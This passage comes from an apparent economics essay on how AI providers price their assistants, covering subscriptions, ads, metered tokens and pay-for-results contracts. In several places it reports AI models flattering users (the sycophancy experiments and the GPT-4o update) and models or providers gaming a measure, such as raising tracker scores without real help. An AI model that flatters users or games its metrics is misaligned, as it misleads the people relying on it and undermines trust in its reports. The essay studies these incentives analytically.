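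The largest experiment on how sycophancy affects decisions suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,500 participants and gave each of them ten of thirty tasks, such as allocating a portfolio, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without help, chatted with an ordinary AI model or chatted with one that the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic.

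Polarization here means the gap between the final choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. Suppose that in the sharing task, people inclined to be generous give $5 on average and the others give $1. A chatbot that tells both groups they are right should widen that $4 gap.

The ordinary model was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Of the thirty tasks, ten showed a statistically significant narrowing and only one a significant widening. In tasks with a correct answer, participants' accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think the model gave enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3%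 had expected the chatbot to polarize choices.

Sycophancy still removed most of the depolarizing effect. The model with the extra instruction was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument, and its users' choices were not significantly more or less polarized than those of people who had no chat.

The most relevant result for pricing is that participants, who rated the chatbot after each decision, found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, in a choice with real consequences, although this result was only weakly significant (p < 0.10). If these results hold outside the laboratory, a provider that depends on renewals would lose money by making its assistant much more flattering.

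However, the comparison starts from a model that was already sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that the baseline model's sycophancy was about typical, with no clear trend over time. They suggest that current models may already be close to the level of validation users like best. That is only partly reassuring, because providers could have found this level by watching what users like. Testing whether users would leave a blunter assistant would require offering them one.

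Other experiments are closer to the worrying conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann cite Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), who had participants talk to a chatbot about a past conflict with another person. Those whose chatbot was instructed to be sycophantic were less willing to repair the relationship than those whose chatbot was instructed to push back. Being less willing is bad for users and for the other person, who isn't in the conversation. But the experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it's unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot made people less willing or the other one made them more willing. In another experiment Conlon and Schwardmann cite, standard models had no effect on attitudes to four divisive political issues.

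Participants in one experiment disliked extra flattery, while OpenAI's trial users reportedly returned to it more often, and the difference may lie in the tasks. Someone deciding how to invest a small sum has a reason to want counterarguments, whereas someone describing a quarrel or a sleepless night may want comfort. An average can also hide how a minority reacts. OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH even though its testers liked it, and a company could gain on average from a model that most people find slightly more pleasant and a few cannot stop using. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that frequent AI users were easier to polarize, and if anything the chats depolarized them more, but their participants were making economic choices and had little opportunity to become attached.

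### Is the revenue model the cause?

None of these studies varies how the provider earns money. Conlon and Schwardmann changed the instructions given to a model, and OpenAI's A/B tests compared versions of a model inside one company. They show what users reward, but not whether a particular pricing model leads companies to supply it.

Advertising revenue can't have caused the GPT-4o update, which came nearly ten months before ChatGPT's first ads, although plans for future advertising could conceivably have made a large audience more attractive. Subscriptions didn't necessarily cause it either, because OpenAI had other reasons to want more users. It was competing with Google, raising money at very high valuations and serving hundreds of millions of people who paid nothing. Anthropic also sells subscriptions and had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, while OpenAI released the update three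 years later without one. The two companies made money in similar enough ways that the difference probably came from their internal processes.

OpenAI introduced ads country by country, which offers a chance to learn more about their effect on answers. It began in the United States in February 2026, announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and had reached Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. A researcher who had asked the same questions in each country throughout could check whether answers became longer, warmer or more likely to end with a question once ads arrived. But if OpenAI trains one model for everybody, a change in training would reach all countries at once, including subscribers who see no ads. The comparison would then show no difference between countries, even if advertising had changed the model a great deal.

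### What advertising adds

OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans. Go costs $8 a month in the United States, so some users pay and still see ads. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that annualized ad revenue rose from $1 billion in August to $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The $3 billion figure is extrapolated from a seasonal peak, so it probably overstates revenue for a full year. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers now use the system, up from 20,000 in late August, and that it operates in more than 80 countries.

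Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income, about 6% of roughly $50 billion a year according to 虎嗅网. If about 900 million weekly users pay nothing, $2 billion in ad revenue comes to around $2.20 a year for each of them. Ads shown to a hundred free users bring in about $220 a year, slightly less than the $240 from a single Plus subscription. This is a rough average, because some countries have no ads and Go subscribers see them too, but it shows why OpenAI would be foolish to sell a few more ads if doing so drove away people who might upgrade.

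The balance between subscription and advertising income could change, because a business whose other income has stalled will naturally focus more on the part that is growing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's total revenue had been flat for two months and was about 20% below its own expectations, while the company described its ad business as "scaling rapidly".

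A flat fee gives a provider a reason to discourage long sessions, and advertising removes some of that reason. Before ads, a free user's next question only cost the provider money, unless it helped persuade the user to subscribe. Ads can cover that cost if the answer is cheap to produce and the topic is one advertisers want. This could explain why limits on everyday chat for free users were removed in August 2026, though the change could also have been generosity or a response to competitors.

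However, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that most ad campaigns now either pay by the click or use bids optimized for outcomes, so OpenAI isn't quite selling users' time. Five minutes spent choosing a mattress may be worth far more to these advertisers than an evening of aimless conversation. This rewards OpenAI for commercial conversations at least as much as for long ones. A provider that wanted to exploit this could train its assistant to mention products more often, or to suggest buying something the user could manage without.

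OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence answers, that they appear separately with a label, and that the company doesn't optimize for time spent. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past responses to ads. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked on an ad, but not what anyone wrote. Under the launch rules, ads could not appear near sensitive topics such as health, so a person asking about insomnia should not have seen one, though a person asking about mattresses could have.

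These rules cover the most obvious abuse, selling a place in the answer. They do less to stop revenue from gradually influencing how the model behaves. A team could keep ads and answers strictly apart and still choose between two versions of a model based on which brought more people back to see more ads. OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent does not cover return visits, which the company has said it watches.

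It is also hard for users to check whether ads affect answers, because a biased recommendation can look much like an unbiased one. When OpenAI launched ads, it let free users turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. A researcher could therefore put the same shopping questions to two free accounts, one with ads and one without, and see whether advertisers' products came up more often in the account with ads. Both accounts would presumably use the same model, whereas free and paid plans use different ones. The test would still miss any bias that training had built into every copy of the model.

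The evidence on trust is mixed. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the pilot had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues (2026) in which an advertising label on a product that users had asked for reduced their trust in the AI, because the AI seemed less neutral. They also cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, 27% of whom said advertising would make them less willing to use personalization. People often say they will change their habits and then don't, so OpenAI's internal data would be better evidence if it were public.

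### Access against independence

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they pay for people who can't or won't subscribe. Running a free service for a billion people costs a lot, and OpenAI said that ads would let more people use its tools with fewer limits. This argument is serious because twenty dollars a month is a large sum in much of the world, and a good free answer with an ad below it is better for most people than no answer. The argument also suits OpenAI's financial interests, since the company expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year.

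Anthropic's case for keeping Claude free of ads is about trust. People tell an assistant more than they would type into a search engine, and Anthropic says an appreciable portion of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal. It also argues that the effects of an advertising goal would be hard to predict, because researchers don't yet understand well how the goals they set for a model affect its behaviour. And it expects advertising to spread once a company has revenue targets that depend on it. OpenAI's plans give some support to this last point. In August it said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, which sounds like less separation between ads and conversations in future.

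Anthropic gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would, because it focuses on businesses and developers, who pay for what they use, and because its promise not to run them helps sell Claude to companies that worry about confidentiality. The promise isn't permanent, since Anthropic says only that it would explain its reasons if it had to revisit the decision. Anthropic also overstates its case when it writes that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". A flat subscription gives Anthropic a reason to seek renewals and to favor answers that cost little to produce, and both can conflict with helpfulness. Anthropic can fairly claim that no third party pays it to influence what Claude recommends.

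### When is an ad worth showing?

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* turns the conflict between ads and subscriptions into a rule for a single answer to a user who doesn't subscribe. The provider weighs what an ad would earn now against the better chance of keeping the user, and eventually selling a subscription, without one. Computing costs are the same either way, so they cancel out, and the provider should show the ad if

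R × P ≥ β × (V_free − V_ad).

R is what the ad earns if the user reads the answer, and P is the chance that they do. V_free is the expected future profit from this user after an answer without an ad, and V_ad is the expected future profit after an answer with one. β is the discount factor, which is slightly below 1 because money later is worth less than money now.

Suppose the ad earns 2 cents and the chance that the user reads the answer is 90%. The left side is 1.8 cents. If an ad-free answer raises the chance of a subscription worth $60 by 0.05 percentage points, it adds 3 cents in future profit, or 2.85 cents with a β of 0.95, so the provider should leave the ad out. If the same user asks about hotels and the ad would earn 10 cents, the left side rises to 9 cents and the provider should include the ad.

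Under the rule, the provider shows fewer ads to people who strongly dislike them, and on questions where an ad-free answer would do most to win a subscriber. A more patient provider also shows fewer ads. So does one with stronger competitors, although this result needs an additional assumption about how competition affects the future value of an ad-free answer. The model also includes an incentive to show more ads, because people who have seen many become more willing to pay to remove them.

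The paper's simulations follow 500 users over 20 periods. Always showing ads brings in more money early on but loses users and slows subscription growth, and switching to ad-free answers later doesn't make up for this. The model assumes that ads drive users away and that ad-free answers bring them back, so these results illustrate the assumptions more than they test them. If OpenAI's report of unharmed trust is correct, ads drive away few users, and the best policy includes more ads than the simulations suggest.

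The model also has an important limitation, since its provider can affect retention only through ads. A real provider can also make its assistant more agreeable, which might keep people coming back whether or not they see ads. The prospect of a subscription discourages a provider from showing too many ads, but it also makes flattery more profitable if flattery improves retention.

### Who gains from wider access?

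Ji and colleagues model all of a monopoly provider's plans together. The model gives some support to OpenAI's access argument and also shows who might pay for that access.

Each consumer places some value θ, between 0 and 1, on the quality of answers. The provider can't see θ, so it has to design plans and let people choose. After allowing for the premium revenue that the provider loses when a better cheap plan tempts others to switch down, the value of serving a consumer is

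v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ),

where F(θ) is the share of consumers with a value of θ or less and f(θ) is the density of consumers at that value. If consumers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this simplifies to 2θ − 1, which is negative for everyone below one half. A provider that relied only on subscriptions would offer those people nothing useful, even though all of them would get something out of it. Ad revenue can make some of them worth serving.

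This gain in access goes to people on plans that rely fully on ads. People on the middle plans, which combine a fee with some ads, lose because their plans get worse, and premium users lose because they pay more for an unchanged service.

Go is ChatGPT's closest equivalent to a plan with both a fee and ads. It was available in 171 countries before the ads arrived, so its subscribers could in principle compare the service before and after. The model's starting point fits ChatGPT less well, because a monopolist in the model would not have served many of the people who used OpenAI's free plan. OpenAI ran that plan without ads for more than three years, using investors' money and hoping that users would upgrade. The access argument is therefore strongest as a claim about the future, when investors may be less willing to cover the cost.

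In some settings of the model, consumers as a group do best when regulation caps ads at a moderate level. A ban can hurt consumers by removing the revenue that paid for their service, and unlimited ads can hurt them by making the service worse. A moderate cap limits the damage to the cheaper plans, which makes them a better alternative for premium users and forces the provider to charge those users less. Ji and colleagues don't claim to know where the cap should be for a real assistant, and a market with several competing providers might need a different one.

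Cheaper computing improves the service but doesn't solve the problem. In the model, as computing costs fall, people on partly ad-supported plans get better answers and fewer ads. But a more capable assistant makes the remaining ads more valuable, because it is better at inferring what the user wants to buy. If costs fall far enough, total advertising revenue ends up higher than before.

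## What can paying for results fix in theory, and what does it distort?

Under flat fees, advertising and metered pricing, the provider's income doesn't depend directly on whether a particular answer was good. Paying for results would create that link, and economists' models show fairly clearly when such contracts help and when they backfire.

### What metered customers can't check

A customer who pays by the token can at least see when an answer is padded. But many models also reason in tokens that the provider bills for and doesn't show, so the customer can't tell whether that reasoning was useful.

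Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, compare metered charges for this hidden work with a fixed price per request. They ran five model deployments on 106 programming tasks. For the three deployments with published prices, the bill always rose faster than the cost of computing as the model made more attempts at a task. A metered provider that controls the number of attempts therefore has a reason to make more of them, although its incentive also depends on how it pays the cloud company that runs the model. A provider that charges a fixed price per request usually has no reason to add attempts and often has a reason to cut them.

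Extra computing can be worthwhile. Suppose extra attempts raise the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, cost 4 cents in computing and cause a delay the user would pay 1 cent to avoid. The attempts are worth making if the user values a correct answer at more than 50 cents (5 cents / 0.10). A fixed price leads to too little computing for a user who values it at $2, while metered pricing leads to too much for one who values it at 20 cents. In Feng and Stiller's model, the customer pays under either pricing rule even if the answer is wrong or the service gives up without answering.

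A provider that charges by the token could overstate the count, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus", which a model might produce as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. Competition could make this worse, because a provider that advertised a per-token price 20% below its rivals' and reported 25% more tokens would collect the same revenue per answer while looking cheaper.

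Publishing the probability of each token would make a crude version of this trick easy to spot, because the model would almost never have split the word that way. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest believable split is computationally hard, but a simple shortcut still worked on answers to 600 real prompts. With one small Llama model, the shortcut overcharged by up to 11.2% when the sampling settings allowed many unlikely tokens, and by only 0.28% under the strictest settings they tried. The experiment shows that a provider could cheat this way, but it isn't evidence that any provider has.

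*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test for overreported token counts, in which an auditor sends one prompt after another and checks the reported counts. The auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which are available for models that anyone can download but not for most commercial ones, unless a regulator demands access. A simpler remedy is to charge by the character. At about four characters per token, $10 per million tokens is equivalent to $2.50 per million characters. The provider then gains nothing by splitting words into more tokens, but it still earns more from longer answers and has no reason to use a better model.

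The most direct threat to quality is that a provider bills for one model and runs a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) describes several ways to do this, such as running a compressed copy of the advertised model or sending only some requests to a substitute. Partial substitution is particularly hard to catch. If a provider diverts one request in ten to a model that costs a fifth as much, it saves 8% of its computing costs while the advertised model still answers 90% of requests. An auditor who sees only text also has to allow for differences that substitution didn't cause. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), providers choose their own sampling settings and default instructions, usually without documenting them, so an honest provider's answers may differ from those the auditor gets by running the same model.

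There is some evidence that substitution happens, at least among gateways, which resell access to many companies' models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of silent downgrades, switched models and billing errors there. Some of these may be honest mistakes, and they are weak evidence of what a company like Anthropic or OpenAI does with its own models. A flat fee doesn't protect customers from substitution either.

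### A contract that rewards the better model

A user who can't see which model ran can still pay according to how the answer turned out. Economists call the provider's choice of model a hidden action. The user sees only a signal, such as whether the answer passes a test. A better model makes a good signal more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Before the work starts, the user promises a payment for each possible signal. These payments can't be negative, so the user can withhold payment for a bad answer but can't fine the provider.

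Suppose a good answer is worth 50 cents to the user. A cheap model costs the provider 1 cent per answer and gives a good answer half the time. A strong model costs 5 cents and gives a good answer 80% of the time. If the user could see which model ran, they would pay 5 cents for the strong one. Their average gain would be 40 − 5 = 35 cents per answer, compared with 25 − 1 = 24 cents from the cheap one.

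The user can't see this, but they do have a test that good answers pass and bad ones fail. They pay t cents for a pass and nothing for a fail. The provider prefers the strong model if

0.8t − 5 ≥ 0.5t − 1,

which requires t to be at least 13.3 cents. The average payment is then 0.8 × 13.3, or 10.7 cents, and the user gains 29.3 cents. That is better than the 24 cents from the cheap model, but the provider now makes 5.7 cents on work that costs it 5. The user has to leave it this profit, because a smaller reward would make the cheap model more attractive.

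Fining the provider for failures would remove its extra profit. If the user could pay 7.7 cents for a pass and collect 5.7 cents for a fail, the provider would still choose the strong model but would only break even. Few providers would sign such a contract with a stranger who also runs the test.

A noisy test makes the contract more expensive, and paying for results protects quality only if test results differ enough between good and bad work. Suppose the user's test passes 70% of the strong model's answers and 60% of the cheap model's. The reward for a pass now has to be 40 cents, which makes the average payment 28 cents. The user would gain only 12 cents, so they should pay a cent for the cheap model and accept its answers.

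Providers also choose how long a model works on an answer. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) describes a provider that secretly chooses both the AI model and the number of tokens, and receives a share of the value it produces. Extra tokens improve accuracy, but by less and less. In this setup, each of the two AI models has a minimum share below which using it is unprofitable, and there may be a higher share at which the provider switches from the cheap model to the capable one.

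In an example with invented numbers, the cheap model can reach at most 60% accuracy and is worth running once the provider gets more than 4% of the value, while the capable model can reach 90% and needs more than 9%. By the paper's formulas, a provider that receives 20% chooses the cheap model and gets 48% of answers right. It switches to the capable model only at a share of about 42%, which raises accuracy to about 71%. If each percentage point of accuracy is worth $1, the user keeps $38.40 at the 20% share and about $41 at the 42% share. The user would keep $44.10 if the provider ran the capable model for a 30% share, but at that share the provider would still choose the cheap one.

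Sreenivas and Larson fitted the model to pairs of downloadable AI models answering mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Simple learning programs playing the two parties settled on contracts close to the predicted ones, which suggests that the parties wouldn't need to solve the equations. But the questions had known answers, so accuracy was easy to measure. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can respond to it. Here the provider's staff or routing software can respond by choosing which AI model to use, so the AI model needn't know how the user pays.

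### When checking costs more than the answer

Most questions have no answer key, and a careful check can cost far more than the answer. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts in which the user looks at a cheap, rough signal before deciding whether to pay for a careful check.

Saig and colleagues used answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each answer with one from a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo. The provider could secretly run GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The free signal was whether the answer had at least 250 characters. The proper check was a human comparison with the reference answer, which cost 30 cents per comparison. They assumed that an answer that beat the reference was worth $2 to the user.

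In the best contract, the user checks only short answers and pays 47 cents if one beats the reference. Long answers earn 3 cents without a check. The best answers were usually long, but length barely distinguishes GPT-4o from GPT-4o mini, whose answers were long 89% and 90% of the time, respectively. A short answer that beats the reference is better evidence that GPT-4o wrote it, and the user pays for a check only 11% of the time.

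Based on the published probabilities, a provider using GPT-4o expects to be paid about 5.1 cents per answer and spends about half a cent on computing, which leaves 4.6 cents. Either of the other models would leave it about 4.5 cents, and that small difference is enough to give the provider a reason to choose GPT-4o. The user spends about 8.4 cents per answer, including 3.3 cents on checks, and gets an answer worth $1.08 on average, for a gain of $1.00.

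That gain is 14% higher than under the best simpler contract, which, according to Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, depends only on length. The simpler contract's gain works out to about 88 cents, the same as the average value of a GPT-4o mini answer. So the user's realistic alternative is to accept the cheaper model and pay almost nothing. GPT-4o adds 20 cents of value, of which the payments and checks use up about 8.

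Saig and colleagues computed these contracts from benchmark data, so no real provider responded to them. The three models are also old. The $2 value is a rough guess based on retail profit margins, although the advantage remained when they made checks up to five times cheaper or more expensive. When they resampled the prompts, the adaptive contract was strictly better about 90% of the time, and in those cases it usually gained between 1.5% and 21%. The benefit is therefore probably real for this data, but its size is uncertain.

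Checking every answer could cost more than an ordinary subscription. Checking 300 answers a month at 30 cents each would cost $90. If only 11% of the answers needed a check, the cost would still be about $10, half the price of a $20 subscription.

The cost of inspection can cancel the user's whole benefit. In an example from Saig and colleagues, the provider can do nothing, at no cost, or spend $1 on work worth $2 to the user. The user can't tell which it did without a $1 inspection. The work would create a gain of $1, but the user has to pay $1 for it and $1 for the inspection, and so gains nothing. An ordinary contract without inspections always leaves the user part of the gain because what the user can observe for free carries some information about the work, but in this example it carries none.

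Checking answers at random can save the user money. In the earlier two-model example, the user could test one answer in a hundred and pay $13.33 for a pass instead of 13.3 cents. The provider's average reward would be the same, and the user would run 99% fewer tests. Testing one in a thousand and paying $133 would save even more, and so on without limit, but real budgets and a provider's dislike of uncertain pay rule this out. Saig and colleagues therefore consider more realistic versions, such as one where a check can only reduce the payment. Random checks can still help, but the saving was only about 3 to 4% in the example they constructed to prove it.

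Their second experiment used SWE-Bench, a set of 500 real software bugs with automatic tests. It suits this kind of contract much better. GPT-5 fixed 65% of the bugs, and GPT-5 mini fixed 59.8% at about an eighth of the cost. Saig and colleagues assumed the customer always wanted GPT-5, but a customer might reasonably decide that fixing five more bugs in a hundred wasn't worth the higher computing bill, let alone the cost of a contract to enforce the choice.

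### What the measure leaves out

Even when the user can observe a result, paying for it can distort effort if it covers only part of what they want. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates this with proposals to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. Both could be right, because a reward affects how hard people work and how they divide their effort.

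Providers can do further damage by gaming a measure, which means raising the recorded figure without producing the result it stands for. For example, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to students.

The user with insomnia can serve as an example. Suppose they pay according to the hours of sleep on a tracker. Let e₁ be the provider's effort on advice that really improves sleep, e₂ its effort on spotting signs of an illness that needs a doctor, and g its effort on gaming, such as getting the user to lie still with the tracker on. The value to the user, the measure and the provider's cost are

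value = e₁ + e₂
measure = e₁ + g
cost = (e₁² + e₂² + g²) / 2.

If effort could go wherever it did the most good, the provider would set e₁ and e₂ to 1 and g to 0. The value would be 2 and the cost 1, leaving a surplus (value minus cost) of 1.

If the user pays b for each unit of the measure, the provider raises each kind of effort until another unit costs as much as it earns. This gives e₁ = b, g = b and e₂ = 0, so the provider puts as much effort into gaming the measure as into helping, and none into looking for an illness. The value is b and the cost is (b² + b²) / 2 = b², so the surplus is b − b², which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at b = 1/2.

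| Payment rate b | Value to the user | Payment | Provider's cost | Surplus | User's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Even at the best rate, 1/2, three quarters of the possible surplus is lost. Half of the possible surplus is lost because nothing rewards e₂, and another quarter because gaming wastes effort and forces the user to choose a weaker reward. The provider also takes all the surplus that remains. The user could share in it if the provider paid upfront for the contract, but an ordinary user can't expect that. Without an upfront payment, the user does best at a rate of 1/4.

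In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) showed that a contract based on an imperfect measure generally falls short of the ideal, even if the provider doesn't mind risk. The size of the shortfall depends on what is essentially the correlation between effort's effect on the measure and its effect on value. This correlation can be low even for a measure that tracked value in past data, if people can raise the measure in useless ways once their pay depends on it.

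When effort is divided among several tasks, the equivalent statistic is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, one listing what a unit of each type of effort adds to value and the other what it adds to the measure. For e₁, e₂ and g, these vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so the cosine is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 1/2. Its square, 1/4, is the share of the ideal surplus that the best contract achieves, which matches the 0.25 above.

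The statistic is useful for comparing possible improvements. If the user made gaming impossible, the measure would be e₁ alone and the best contract would achieve half of the ideal surplus. If the user didn't prevent gaming but found a way to record e₂, the measure would be e₁ + e₂ + g and the share would rise to two thirds. In this example, at least, recording e₂ helps more than preventing gaming.

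Even this poor contract beats a flat fee in the table, because a provider with b = 0 does nothing. In practice, a flat-fee provider wants renewals. Suppose renewals give it 30% of the value of any real help and nothing for gaming. With a flat fee, it then sets e₁ and e₂ to 0.3, and the surplus is 0.6 − 0.09 = 0.51, twice what the best results contract achieves without renewals. The user would do better still by adding a payment for results to the flat fee, at a rate of 0.35 instead of 0.5, for a surplus of about 0.63. The more a provider already cares about keeping its customers, the lower the best rate for that added payment.

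A pure flat fee can win if the two kinds of real work compete for the same effort, which is the case that interests Holmstrom and Milgrom most. Leave gaming aside, and suppose the provider would do some of each kind of work without a bonus. If it does one more unit of measured work, it does s fewer units of unmeasured work. Call the value of a unit of measured work B₁ and that of a unit of unmeasured work B₂. An extra unit of measured work is then really worth B₁ − sB₂, and if the measure is accurate, the best payment rate is

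b = B₁ − sB₂.

Suppose each extra hour of sleep advice takes half an hour from looking for signs of illness. If an hour of either is worth 1 to the user, the best rate to pay for measured sleep advice is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 an hour. If an hour of looking for signs of illness is worth 2 instead, the best rate is zero, and the user should pay a flat fee. If it is worth more than 2, the user would ideally charge the provider for each measured hour of sleep advice. When the provider dislikes risk, noise in the measure lowers the best positive rate further.

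Holmstrom and Milgrom give a more extreme example of how an accurate measure of one part of a job can be a bad basis for payment. A homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without some of these. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads the contractor to neglect the rest entirely. A fixed price is therefore best, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. This result depends on strong assumptions, notably that the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and is happy to divide it as the homeowner wishes.

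Some evidence from ordinary business supports the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics companies in which the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff rather than using independent agents, who work mostly for commission. They also point out that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The theory explains this difference by the franchisee's stake in the restaurant's long-term value, which balances the temptation to chase short-term sales. Other explanations are possible, and none of these workers is much like an AI provider.

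An AI assistant's tasks may not compete in this way. A stronger model will probably give better sleep advice and also be better at noticing an illness, so rewarding one can improve the other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best payment rate is higher when tasks help each other. Results contracts are therefore more promising for choosing a model than for training and adjusting it. Engineers who spend a month raising tracker scores can't spend that month on other work, and an assistant told to discuss sleep hours has less room in its answer for anything else.

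Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other ways to limit the damage. One is to separate tasks that are easy to measure from those that aren't, and offer strong rewards only for the measurable ones. A company could pay by result for an agent that processes refunds, as some companies already do for customer service, and pay a flat fee for one that advises customers. The other is to restrict what the provider can do, for example by banning it from changing how the tracker works. Such a rule can replace part of a reward, but someone has to anticipate the abuse.

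### Who pays when the assistant fails?

Metered pricing charges the user for every attempt, while outcome-based pricing charges only for successes. The provider then pays for failed attempts and has to recover that money from the successful ones. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, the provider must charge at least c / s per success to cover its costs. A request that costs 50 cents to attempt and succeeds half the time therefore needs a price of at least $1. The customer still pays for failures through this higher price, but knows in advance what a success will cost.

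This can still be a good trade, because a large provider can bear the risk more easily. If it charges $1 per success and half of 10,000 independent requests succeed on average, its revenue would typically vary by about $50 around an average of $5,000. A customer with three requests could easily pay for three failures under metered pricing. The provider also knows more about its model's success rate and can do more to improve it.

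Averaging doesn't help if many requests fail for the same reason. If a customer changes its software and the success rate falls from 50% to 40%, the provider still spends $5,000 but collects only $4,000, though it did nothing wrong. A provider that dislikes such risks will charge extra to accept them. The standard theory predicts that pay will depend less on results when those results depend more on luck. In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), Prendergast points out that evidence for this prediction is weak. Companies may therefore use outcome-based pricing even when results are uncertain.

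The customer also keeps more of the risk than one might expect from the price. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) models a firm that pays an AI provider 20% of the value of each verified software fix. An employee who supervises the AI earns $2,400 a week plus 10% of that value. If a fix is worth $100, the firm keeps $70 and needs 35 fixes a week to cover the salary. With only 20 fixes, the provider still collects $400, while the firm loses $1,000. Outcome-based pricing protects the firm from paying for wasted tokens, but supervision is the larger cost here.

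Paying for results also doesn't account for harm. Because payments can't be negative, a disastrous answer costs the provider no more than a useless one, unless the law or the contract makes it liable. Suppose a shortcut raises the success rate by 5 percentage points but does $100 of damage once in every thousand requests. At $1 per success, the provider earns another 5 cents per request on average. If each success is worth $1.50 to the customer, the extra successes are worth 7.5 cents per request but the damage averages 10 cents, so the shortcut does more harm than good.

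A single price also has to cover both easy and hard requests. Suppose half of the requests succeed 80% of the time and the other half 20%, and each attempt costs 50 cents. At $1 per success, the provider makes an average of 30 cents on an easy request and loses 30 cents on a hard one. It breaks even if it accepts every request, so it can make a profit by finding reasons to turn hard ones away. If a competitor offers to handle only the easy requests for 70 cents per success, the provider that accepts everyone is left with the hard ones and has to charge at least $2.50 per success to break even.

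Separate prices would solve this if the provider could tell in advance which requests were hard. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) tested whether AI agents could predict their own token use on programming tasks, and found that they could roughly identify the expensive tasks, but not well enough to set an accurate price. It concludes that charging by consumption will probably remain the most practical option until such predictions improve. Until then, a provider that promises a fixed price per success has to add a margin for its own uncertainty or keep the right to refuse work.

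## How is outcome-based pricing of AI working in practice?

Most experience with outcome-based pricing of AI comes from customer service, where a business pays an AI agent's provider for each customer request the agent resolves. Intercom, one of the first sellers, launched an agent called Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution and has since renamed itself Fin. Salesforce, a much larger seller of business software, agreed in June 2026 to buy the company for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that the purchase had closed.

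Intercom had commercial reasons for choosing outcome-based pricing. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, its head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, says that a customer with 1,000 support staff might need only 200 once Fin worked well. If Intercom had charged per support employee, its revenue would have fallen as Fin improved. Charging per conversation was also difficult because in early 2023 buyers didn't trust AI agents and hesitated to pay for something that might not work.

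### From first message to invoice

Suppose a customer buys an $80 coffee machine from an online shop and it won't start. They open the shop's chat window, and the AI agent tells them to hold down the reset button for ten seconds. How much the shop owes the agent's vendor depends on what the customer does next.

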